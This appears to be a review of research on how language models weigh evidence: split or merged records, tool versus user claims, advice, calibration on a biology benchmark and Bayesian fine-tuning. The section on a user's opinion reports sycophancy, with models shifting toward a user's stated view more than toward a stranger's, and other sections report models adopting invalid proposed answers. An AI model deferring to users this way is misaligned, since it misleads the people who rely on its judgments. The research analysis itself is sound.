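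In four small open models, splitting passages from a single document into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. However, the four-record version also contained more headers and labels. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same six slots, labels and length, and varied only how many slots held the text, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points. It stayed positive in all 16 comparisons, though four of the intervals included zero. Much of the original effect may therefore come from the extra headers and labels rather than from dividing the text.

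These questions have no exact posterior, so the shifts measure sensitivity rather than error. A reader who sees four records without knowing their origin may reasonably guess that more than one author wrote them. The layout is then evidence, but it is misleading when software has split one document into pieces.

A further experiment makes this charitable reading less convincing. Liu and colleagues invented 48 pairs of products and wrote two kinds of text about them. In one, four passages in different genres restated the same three facts from a marketing brief. In the other, the passages reported separate findings, such as a laboratory test and service records. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the supported answer changed when the text filled four slots instead of one.

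| Model | Four passages from one brief | Four independent findings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +18.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | +9.7 | +5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −4.4 | +3.0 |

The layout clearly influences these models, but not through anything as systematic as counting sources. If the models used record boundaries as a sign of independence, the boundaries should have mattered most where the contents really were independent, but in three of the four models they mattered more for the repeated marketing facts. The averages also combine very different results from the two orders of presentation. For Qwen3 8B, the effect in the last column was +41 points in one order and −50 in the other.

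In Shao and colleagues' problems, by contrast, grouping the reports under source headings hardly changed the average error of the four commercial models. This is probably due to the prompts as well as the models, because Shao and colleagues' prompts stated the dependence and labelled the source of every report in both layouts, whereas in Liu and colleagues' prompts the boundaries were one of the few clues to where the text came from. The average also hid small differences between models. At a dependence of 0.3, grouping made Haiku slightly worse and Luna slightly better.

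### A claim against what the model already favours

Second-hand evidence often takes the form of a proposed answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how such a proposal competes with the answers a model already favours from its training. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator that reports 137. They first measured the probability a model gave to each possible answer with no outside help. Then they showed it a value, either as a tool's output or in a user's sentence, and measured the probabilities again. Their model of the change is

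log odds after = w × log odds before + tilt

where the odds compare the proposed value with the true one, and the tilt is a push towards the proposed value that depends on the source, the wording and any check the model makes. The weight w is Grether's prior coefficient (Kawada and Kellis write it as 1 + a, so their a is zero for a Bayesian). They estimated it by showing different wrong values for the same problem and seeing how far differences in prior support survived.

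The weight a model gave its earlier view (w) was between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine open models on arithmetic. It was between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 combinations of models and other subjects. All of these weights are lower than Bayes' rule appears to require.

One defence of the models is that w should equal 1 only if the source is equally likely to make each of the errors shown. If the source tends to report wrong values to which the model already gives high probability, its report of such a value is weaker evidence, because the source would often report that value by mistake. If the source's errors followed the model's own probabilities exactly, this weakening would cancel the effect of the value's higher prior probability, and a perfect Bayesian would have a w of 0.

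The second defence is that the initial probabilities may be too extreme. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had to divide Gemma 3 12B's output scores by 3.3 to make its confidence match its accuracy on geography questions. Dividing log odds by 3.3 is the same as giving them a weight of 0.30, well inside Kawada and Kellis's range. This defence works only if the probabilities after the proposal are not too extreme in the same way.

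Neither defence explains why, in all nine models, w was lower when the value came from a tool than when it came from a user. The table shows both weights for six of the models. It also shows what happens to two proposed values when one started out 100 times as probable as the other and everything else is equal.

| Model | w, tool | w, user | Hundredfold gap becomes, tool | Hundredfold gap becomes, user |
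|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 7 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 8 | 50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 5 | 8 |

A model can reasonably trust a calculator more than a person's recollection, but that extra trust belongs in the likelihood ratio, not in the weight on the prior. Suppose one value starts at odds of 1 to 10 and another at 1 to 1,000. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 should bring them to 1,000 to 1 and 10 to 1. A user with a ratio of 20 should bring them to 2 to 1 and 1 to 50. The hundredfold gap between the values remains in both cases. With Gemma 4 E4B, the gap vanished when a tool reported the value, so the value's initial implausibility no longer mattered. Shared errors don't explain the difference between tools and users either,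 because a person seems more likely than a calculator to make the mistakes a language model is prone to, which would lower w for users, not for tools.

The models also moved further towards a tool's answer in general. That can be justified if tool outputs are more accurate and nobody else can write in the tool's place. But a user could get some of the same trust through wording. Users who wrote "My calculator showed" a value persuaded all nine models more often than users who wrote "I believe the answer is" that value, with a median gap of 18 percentage points. A claim to have used a calculator deserves extra weight only to the extent that people who make it are telling the truth.

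A source's errors can also be correlated with those of the model that reads its claims. Gemma 4 31B accepted carefully matched wrong values 6% of the time, but accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time. A Bayesian would also end up more confident in a value it already favoured. The problem arises if the source learned from similar text and makes the same mistakes, because its agreement is then only partly independent evidence.

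Some results are hard to defend on any assumption about the source. Kawada and Kellis's fitted curves imply that, for five of the nine models, showing the correct answer lowered accuracy on a range of problems. In another test, twelve models had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a set of logical conditions, and a tool or user proposed an invalid solution. The models adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials. When asked separately to check the same proposals, with space to work through them, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90%. Qwen3 32B rejected all of the proposals, even though it adopted all of them when solving the problems.

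Kawada and Kellis also sent two messages in a row. Their model predicts that a language model reading the second message discounts everything before it, including the first message. If w = 0.4 and two independent reports each multiply the odds by 4, even odds would become 4^1.4 to 1, or 87%, instead of the correct 94%. The language models behaved roughly this way. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later messages counted for more, much as older flips counted for less in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment. Such a rule gives independent reports too little weight and copies too much, since a copy should leave the answer at 80%. But the language models largely ignored an identical repeat, so they did distinguish repetition from new support.

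That result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that four copies of one record shifted answers by 9 to 52 points in six open models, but the setups differ in several ways. For example, a tool message repeated verbatim in one conversation is easy to recognise as a repeat, while the same text in several records of a search result could look like several publications that agree.

### A user's opinion as evidence

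When a user says "I believe this will happen", a model can reasonably move towards that view, since people's opinions carry some information. Researchers call moving further than that in order to agree sycophancy. To separate the two, Atwell and colleagues asked for the same probability in three versions of a prompt. The first contained evidence but no opinion, the second added that a person with a common first name believed the claim, and the third replaced that person with "I". The change in probability from the first version to the second measures the response to an opinion, whoever holds it. They attribute any further change in the third version to sycophancy.

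The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shifts as factors that multiply the odds. This conversion assumes that the published log odds use natural logarithms.

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
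| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The user's opinion had more influence than the named stranger's in every model, but the size of the difference varied widely. A factor of 3.2 turns 50% into 76%, while a factor of 1.07 turns it into 52%. Since the prompt gave no reason to think the user knew more than the stranger, the large factors are good evidence of deference. The small ones could reflect a sensible guess that the user knows more about the situation. The comparison also uses the response to the stranger as its baseline without testing whether that response was right. An experimenter could test this by stating how often the stranger's past opinions had been correct.

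The other measure compares the model's answer with the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Atwell and colleagues report that agreeing with the user increased the error when the model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The first result is true by definition, because they selected cases in which the answer was already above the implied posterior and the user's opinion raised it further. The implied posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, so even a fully justified response to that opinion can count as an error. Across all cases, the two effects nearly cancelled, changing the typical error by between −3 and +6 percentage points.

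Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own answers that best fitted Bayes' rule, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The extra factor for the user fell from 3.20 to 1.13, but the factor for a third party unexpectedly rose from 0.96 to 1.93. The tuned model treated the two more alike, partly because it now followed the third party. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers, resulted in a factor of 1.34 for the third party and an extra factor of 1.50 for the user. With either method, a stated opinion from the user still doubled the odds.

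### Advice and the model's first answer

If experimenters state an adviser's accuracy, they can calculate exactly how much its opinion should count. Kumaran and colleagues did this with questions such as whether a town's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3. A model gave an answer, and they read its confidence from the token probabilities. They then gave the model a second prompt with an answer attributed to another language model, whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final choice. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could choose whether it agreed with the model's first answer. They either left that first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

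If a model chose an answer without any working, seeing that answer later should make no difference, because the model still has the knowledge that produced it and has already counted that evidence. Yet Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When it received no advice, its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible, but almost exactly right if it was hidden. When Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it usually corrected the error, so it wasn't simply copying the text.

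When its first answer was hidden, Gemma gave far too much weight to the adviser's disagreement. A Bayesian should switch only if its confidence in its first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was described as 70% accurate, Gemma usually switched even from answers it held with up to 96% confidence. With an adviser described as 60% accurate, it usually switched at up to 92% confidence. Even when the adviser was described as no better than chance, Gemma usually switched from answers it held with less than 77% confidence. Some of these switches are random, since Gemma also changed some hidden answers without any advice.

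Averaged over all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreeing advice 1.095 times. Some of this asymmetry arises because the ratios compare changes in percentage points, and confidence that is already high has little room to rise. For a model that is 80% confident and has an 80% accurate adviser, doubling the weight of all advice would give ratios of 2.0 for disagreement and 1.3 for agreement. But the scale doesn't explain all of the asymmetry. In the same example, the published ratios correspond to evidence coefficients of about 3.6 for disagreement and 1.2 for agreement.

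Kumaran and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o1-preview also favor an earlier answer when it is visible, and that GPT-4o also responds too strongly to disagreement. They couldn't check the second result in o1-preview because its token probabilities weren't available. All of these models are now old. In Gemma, the two errors partly offset each other when the first answer is visible and the advice opposes it. Its final confidence in that answer was 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden.

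## Judging hypotheses from biological experiments

The likelihood ratio of a laboratory result is usually unknown, unlike that of an adviser with a stated accuracy. If a drug makes a gene more active in skin cancer cells, nobody knows exactly how much that should raise the probability that it does the same in stomach cancer cells. Igoe and colleagues test models on this kind of evidence by comparing their updates with how the hypotheses turned out. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 hypotheses, each tested directly in a real experiment. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the direct test, and states the probability that the direct test supports the hypothesis.

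In one episode, the hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, makes the gene LINC00342 more active in a stomach cancer cell line. It counts as supported if the deciding experiment found a statistically significant rise of more than about 41%. The prompt gives six results. Encorafenib lowered the gene's activity by about 28% in a lung cancer line and raised it by about 45% in a skin cancer line. Another drug had no clear effect on the gene in the stomach line, and the other three results involve unrelated drugs and cell lines. The hypothesis was supported, but this evidence hardly justifies a confident answer either way.

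That episode comes from Tahoe-100M, a dataset on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells. The second domain uses DepMap, a project that disables genes one at a time to find out which ones a cancer cell line needs to grow. The third uses the GWAS Catalog, a collection of published associations between genetic variants and human traits. In every domain, half the hypotheses are supported.

Bioinformatics experts ranked the types of evidence by relevance. For Tahoe, the order from most to least relevant is the same drug in another cell line, a drug with the same mechanism, a different drug in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and unrelated experiments. Each result in the prompt is labeled with its relation to the hypothesis.

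### Good ranking, poor probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If half the hypotheses were supported, a model that gave those 2% and the rest 1% would have a perfect AUROC but a poor Brier score of 0.48.

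Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show a milder version of this. Their AUROCs were 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288. Igoe and colleagues describe these Brier scores as not significantly better than a constant forecast. In fact, both models did significantly worse than always answering 50% regardless of the evidence, which would score 0.25, because both 95% intervals lie entirely above that value.

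The models' main error was giving probabilities that were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. But the models may have had a sensible prior for a different population of hypotheses. Only about 9% of Tahoe measurements show a significant change, and 9.7% of DepMap's combinations of gene and cell line are dependencies. Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that 50% were supported, and the standard prompt doesn't mention this. The GWAS Catalog, by contrast, consists mostly of positive findings, and Opus 5 did better on it, with a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.338 on Tahoe and 0.292 on DepMap. This is what one would expect if the model started from realistic base rates.

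Telling the models to use a prior of 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse. Their ranking would have stayed the same if they had only raised their starting point, so they seem to have had trouble using a stated base rate here too. A correction fitted afterwards worked much better. It multiplies a model's log odds by one constant and adds another, and it brought Opus 5 down to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.206. But the correction needs known outcomes from the same domain, which a researcher working with a new kind of experiment won't have.

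### Measuring updates by their outcomes

To measure individual updates, Igoe and colleagues gave models the same episode repeatedly, adding one result at a time from zero to 16. Each added result produced one update, which they expressed in decibans. They sorted the updates into five groups by size and five by the credence before the update. Among updates that started from similar credences, they compared how often the hypothesis was supported after a large update and after one close to zero.

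If a model's updates are the right size, then among hypotheses with the same starting credence, those it raised by 10 decibans should have ten times the odds of support of those it left unchanged. This check requires no likelihoods, because the strength of the evidence is estimated from the outcomes. Dividing one group's odds by the other's cancels the prior odds, so a prior that is too low throughout doesn't distort the measure. This assumes that hypotheses with the same starting credence were equally likely to be true, which is only roughly the case.

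The outcome slope is the number of decibans by which the true odds change for each deciban of the model's update. Suppose a model assigns every hypothesis a 9% prior probability, then updates each one by −10, 0 or +10 decibans.

| Update in decibans | Model's new probability | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1% | 33% |
| 0 | 9% | 50% |
| +10 | 50% | 67% |

The odds of support are 1 to 1 without an update and 2 to 1 after the positive update. The true odds have doubled, a change of 3 decibans, but the model moved its odds by 10. The slope is 0.3, so the updates are more than three times too large. Yet every probability in the table is too low, because the model started too low. With equally many hypotheses in each row, the AUROC would be 0.65 and the Brier score 0.33. A model can therefore be underconfident, in the sense that its probabilities are too low, and still overreact to evidence.

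Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning first. A slope of 0.13 means its updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, and their intervals excluded 1.

These slopes probably exaggerate the overreaction. Each credence comes from a single randomly sampled answer, which adds noise to the updates and lowers the outcome slope. If noise made up half the variance of the updates, a model whose average updates were exactly right would have a slope of roughly 0.5. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Only one of their models, a trained classifier described below, gives the same number every time, and its slope was 0.41. Sampling noise therefore can't fully explain the overreaction, but the size of the overreaction in the frontier models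 is uncertain.

Opus 5's overreactions to single results also didn't add up to much movement overall. After 16 results, the evidence had moved it towards the right answer by an average of 1.39 decibans, less than it moved any other model and only enough to raise a probability of 50% to 58%. Large updates in opposite directions would partly cancel out, as would noise.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found overreaction, using a different method. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, molecule or reaction conditions. Another language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. As data came in, high credences tended to fall and low ones to rise, which violates the martingale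 property.

Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a credence measured too high by chance will usually be lower the next time. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction in every model, even when they disguised the chemistry as a choice among cars, animals and trees. The first batch of data moved the credences about three times as far as later batches. The overreaction is compatible with the entrenchment reported in *Martingale Score*, where models reasoned further without new experimental data. But the test measures self-consistency, so a model that always jumped from 50% to 90% or 10%, when the evidence supported only 80% or 20%, could pass it on the first update and fail only when later data pulled its credence back.

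### The economists' version of the test

Economists measure over- and underreaction by regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions:

outcome − new forecast = constant + slope × (new forecast − old forecast)

Suppose a forecaster raises an inflation forecast from 2% to 4%, and inflation in such cases averages 3%. The revision is +2 and the average error (outcome minus forecast) is −1, which suggests a slope of −0.5. A negative slope means overreaction, a positive slope means underreaction, and a slope of zero is rational. Igoe and colleagues note that their outcome slope minus 1 is the log-odds counterpart of this coefficient. Here, average inflation is above the original forecast by half the revision, which corresponds to an outcome slope of 0.5.

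A single slope can hide a mixture of errors. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022) found that small and moderate revisions to sales forecasts were too small, but the relationship differed for large ones. The outcome slope gives the largest updates the most weight, so it might also miss underreaction to weak evidence. Averaging forecasts can also hide errors. According to research cited in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), individual professional forecasters typically overreact to economic news even though their average forecast underreacts.

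Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran this regression on Qwen3-32B. They showed the model 40 values of a simulated series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise, and asked it to predict the next two. Each round revealed one more value, so the model forecast each value twice, and the difference between the two forecasts was its revision. The slope was negative for all six settings of ρ they tried, ranging from −0.456 when ρ was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1.

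The larger figure, −0.456, suggests that the revisions were nearly worthless, but it does not show how big they were. When ρ is 0, past values carry no information, the right forecast is always the long-run mean, and every revision is a mistake. If the old and new forecasts vary equally, the slope is then −0.5 however large the revisions are. It is not −1 because each new forecast replaces an old one that was just as uninformed. Random errors in the forecasts also push the slope below zero, because an error that raises the new forecast raises the revision and lowers the forecast error by the same amount.

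Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor changed almost nothing. Adding a paragraph that described the bias helped somewhat when ρ was 1, where the slope went from −0.260 to −0.150, but hardly at all when ρ was 0. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples to predict the mathematically expected value. The slopes shrank to between −0.073 and −0.027, and none were statistically significant. The test used new series of the same kind, so it doesn't establish that the correction would work on other kinds of data.

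Other models did better on similar series. Bini and colleagues found that the forecasts of advanced large models were largely rational, with an implied ρ close to the true value. The difference could come from the models or from how the question was asked. Bini and colleagues showed the series as a graph, whereas Gao and colleagues gave numbers and asked for changes, which may encourage a model to start from the latest value.

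Models show signs of caution instead when they forecast from news. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models received news sources and current prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For events that later happened, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the markets did. This is weak evidence of underreaction. Looking only at events that happened favours whichever forecaster gives higher probabilities, and the comparison is between forecasts rather than between changes in forecasts.

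### Which results move a model

On average, every model in EDB-Bio raised its credence in a hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after refuting ones, and inconclusive results had little effect.

The models were worse at judging relevance. Igoe and colleagues correlated the size of each update with the experts' ranking, and even the best of their trained models reached correlations of only 0.22 on Tahoe, 0.37 on DepMap and 0.18 on GWAS. Compared with the experts' ranking, every model overweighted findings on GWAS that linked the same variant to other traits, and underweighted drugs on Tahoe with the same mechanism as the target drug.

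Igoe and colleagues accept that these disagreements could reflect errors in the ranking as well as in the models. In one published episode, the label "same mechanism" connects artesunate, a malaria drug, with belumosudil, which treats a complication of transplants, apparently because both are inhibitors of some kind. A model is probably right to discount such a match. A small update may also be appropriate when a highly relevant experiment has an inconclusive result.

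A test for a first-position effect placed one compelling result at four different positions in a list of ten. The trained classifier's credence was 1.01 decibans higher when the result came first, enough to raise a credence of 50% to 56%. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen3 and in a trained version.

They also paired a supporting result with an artificial refuting result of equal size, and compared the joint update with the sum of the two separate updates. The gap was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, a factor of 5.7 in the odds. It was 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two experiments on the same drug may not be independent, but that seems unlikely to account for a factor of 5.7. The small gaps mean less if those models' separate updates were also small.

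### Training on a proper scoring rule

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they call Ibis0. All nine researchers work at Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI systems for research, so they have a commercial interest in a trained model that outperforms general ones. They have released the data, code and weights, so others can check the results.

The training uses a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If the true probability is q and the model states p, the expected score is

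q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the score is lowest when p equals q. Two versions of Ibis0 write a probability, one directly and one after reasoning. Each answers the same episode several times, and training reinforces the answers that score better than the average of those answers. The third is a classifier that outputs a number instead of text and learns from log loss. This training requires only outcomes, not the correct posteriors needed to train a model to imitate a Bayesian.

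| Model | Brier score | Brier score after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, direct | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

The middle column shows results after the fitted correction described earlier. Only the classifier keeps a large lead over the frontier models, so much of Ibis0's advantage comes from better-scaled probabilities. The reasoning version ranks hypotheses slightly worse than Opus 5 does.

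Training also improved the size of the updates. The direct version's outcome slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89, and it was the only model whose interval included 1. But 68% of its updates were exactly zero, and the slope excludes these. The classifier made the best forecasts despite a slope of 0.41. On GWAS, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before seeing any results, and the results added only 5 percentage points, so its success there is weak evidence of how it weighs evidence. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high initial probability to genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. On DepMap, where the classifier started near 50%, the results added 18 percentage points.

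To test whether the skill carries over to a new domain, they trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third. The Brier scores were 0.254 on Tahoe, 0.234 on DepMap and 0.299 on GWAS. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so a classifier clearly beat it only on DepMap. The classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

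Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that even the calibration may have carried over because all three domains are balanced at 50%. A model that has learned to centre its answers on 50% will look well calibrated in any balanced domain. Among ordinary Tahoe measurements, where about 9% show a significant change, its probabilities could be far too high. If selecting a balanced set changed only the base rate, a hypothesis that Ibis0 puts at 50% would have about a 9% chance of being true.

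### Choosing the next experiment

A model's updates can also guide research, since a useful experiment is likely to change the model's credence in a hypothesis. This can go wrong if the model doesn't account for earlier results. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found that about 37% fewer findings counted as surprising when GPT-5-mini was shown related earlier results.

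Igoe and colleagues gave models a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments with hidden results. One approach was to ask a model which experiment to run. The other was to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, the average amount by which its result should reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. For example, at a credence of 50%, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment that will move the credence to either 90% or 10% leaves 0.47 bits, so its expected information gain is 0.53 bits. To estimate the gain, a second trained model simulated a supporting and an unsupporting result for each experiment, and the Ibis0 classifier gave its credence in the hypothesis after each result.

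The first experiment chosen by explicit calculation gained 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.062 for the best choice by a prompted model and 0.023 for a random choice. The direct version of Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to choose without this calculation, so the gain came from the calculation as much as from the training.

The comparison is also biased towards the calculation, because the classifier's credences were used both to choose each experiment and to measure how much information its result provided. Since the classifier overreacts, its uncertainty probably falls faster than it should. On another measure, credence in the correct answer, the method needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed Opus 5.

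## Teaching a model to update from a user's choices

Igoe and colleagues trained their models on outcomes. In a simulated task, researchers can instead calculate the correct posterior and train a model to imitate it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a travel assistant that has to work out a user's preferences from the flights the user picks.

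### Inferring preferences from chosen flights

Each conversation has five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight it wanted. After each round, Qiu and colleagues measure the model's accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving it the answers. The task resembles the film recommendations in BayesBench, but its prompt doesn't list the possible types of user.

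Each user has four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight on price means the user prefers cheap flights. Features run from 0 to 1, and a flight's value to the user is the sum of each feature times its weight. The user always picks the flight with the highest value. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero leaves 5^4 − 1 = 624 possible users.

The reference is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by giving all 624 sets of weights θ the same probability, and updates after each choice:

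p(θ | choice) = p(θ) × p(choice | θ) / p(choice)

The likelihood p(choice | θ) is 1 if a user with weights θ would pick that flight and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total probability of all the candidate sets of weights that would lead to that choice. The program then averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight with the highest value under the average weights.

As an invented example, suppose there are only two candidates and only duration and price matter. A bargain hunter weights duration at −0.5 and price at −1, while a hurried traveller weights duration at −1 and price at −0.5.

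| | Duration | Price | Value to bargain hunter | Value to hurried traveller | Value under average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.675 |
| Flight 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Flight 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1.00 | −0.95 | −0.975 |

With each candidate at 50%, the average weights are both −0.75, so the program recommends Flight 2. The user picks Flight 1. That choice has a likelihood of 1 for the bargain hunter and 0 for the hurried traveller, so the bargain hunter's probability becomes 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 100%. The recommendation was wrong but reasonable, given that the two candidates were equally probable beforehand. If both candidates would have picked Flight 1, the choice would have left each at 50%.

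Each choice therefore either eliminates a candidate or leaves its odds against the other survivors unchanged, so the task tests whether a model keeps track of which preferences still fit the user's choices. It can't show whether a model weighs graded evidence correctly (b), because the likelihood ratio between two candidates is never a value like 4 or 9.

Five choices among three flights have only 243 possible outcomes, which is too few to single out one of 624 users. After five rounds, the Bayesian Assistant picks the user's flight 81% of the time. Qiu and colleagues treat this as the best performance any system could achieve, which isn't strictly true. If 60% of the remaining candidates slightly prefer one flight and 40% strongly prefer another, the average weights can favour the second, even though the user is more likely to choose the first.

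### Untrained models hardly improved

Qiu and colleagues tested eight models and 720 people. The people advised only 48 of the 624 users, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with the models' scores. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
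| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models gained less accuracy from four more rounds than people did. The exception, Llama 3 70B, gained 13 points, but it needed five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed at 37% with 30 rounds instead of five, and asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 39%. All of these models are now well out of date.

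Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model failed to update, because the model must also turn preferences into a recommendation. Gemma 2 9B could barely do this even with the correct posterior. When Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for each preference in the prompt, the model's recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

To separate the two steps, they asked the model to rate each of the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and fed the token probabilities of the ratings into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. This gave 48% for Gemma 2 9B, so the model had learned more about the user than its recommendations reflected. But with 30 rounds the figure was 43%. The extra choices should have narrowed the candidates considerably, so this result is better evidence of a failure to update.

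The model's prior also affects how well it does. According to Google Research's project summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use heuristics such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma 2 9B did worse on users whose preferences were further from its initial assumptions. With the coin flips, a strong prior could justify very small updates. It can't justify them here if users always follow their preferences, because a likelihood of zero eliminates a candidate whatever its prior. In one example that Qiu and colleagues examined in detail, Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out.

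### Correct answers or educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. They compared two versions of the training text. In "oracle teaching", the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In "Bayesian teaching", it recommends the flight the Bayesian Assistant would pick, and that pick is wrong about 40% of the time, mostly in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, including on two tasks that were not in the training text.

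| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
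| Web shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Bayesian guesses, including wrong ones, teach the network more than correct answers do, probably because the guesses are less noisy. By the log-loss argument from Müller and colleagues, training on correct answers should also lead to the Bayesian prediction, given enough data. Suppose that, after two rounds, half the remaining candidates would pick the first flight, 30% the second and 20% the third. The correct answer will vary among the three flights in those proportions, for reasons the prompt doesn't reveal, so the network has to average over many similar conversations to learn the pattern. The Bayesian guess is the same every time because it depends only on the prompt.

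One control experiment fits this explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40% of them with random wrong ones, which matches the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. Accuracy after five rounds fell from 61% to 45%. So errors help only if they follow from the evidence, as the Bayesian Assistant's do. But Qiu and colleagues also report that more training examples brought no significant improvement. If that holds for correct answers too, noise can't be the full explanation, since more data should average it out.

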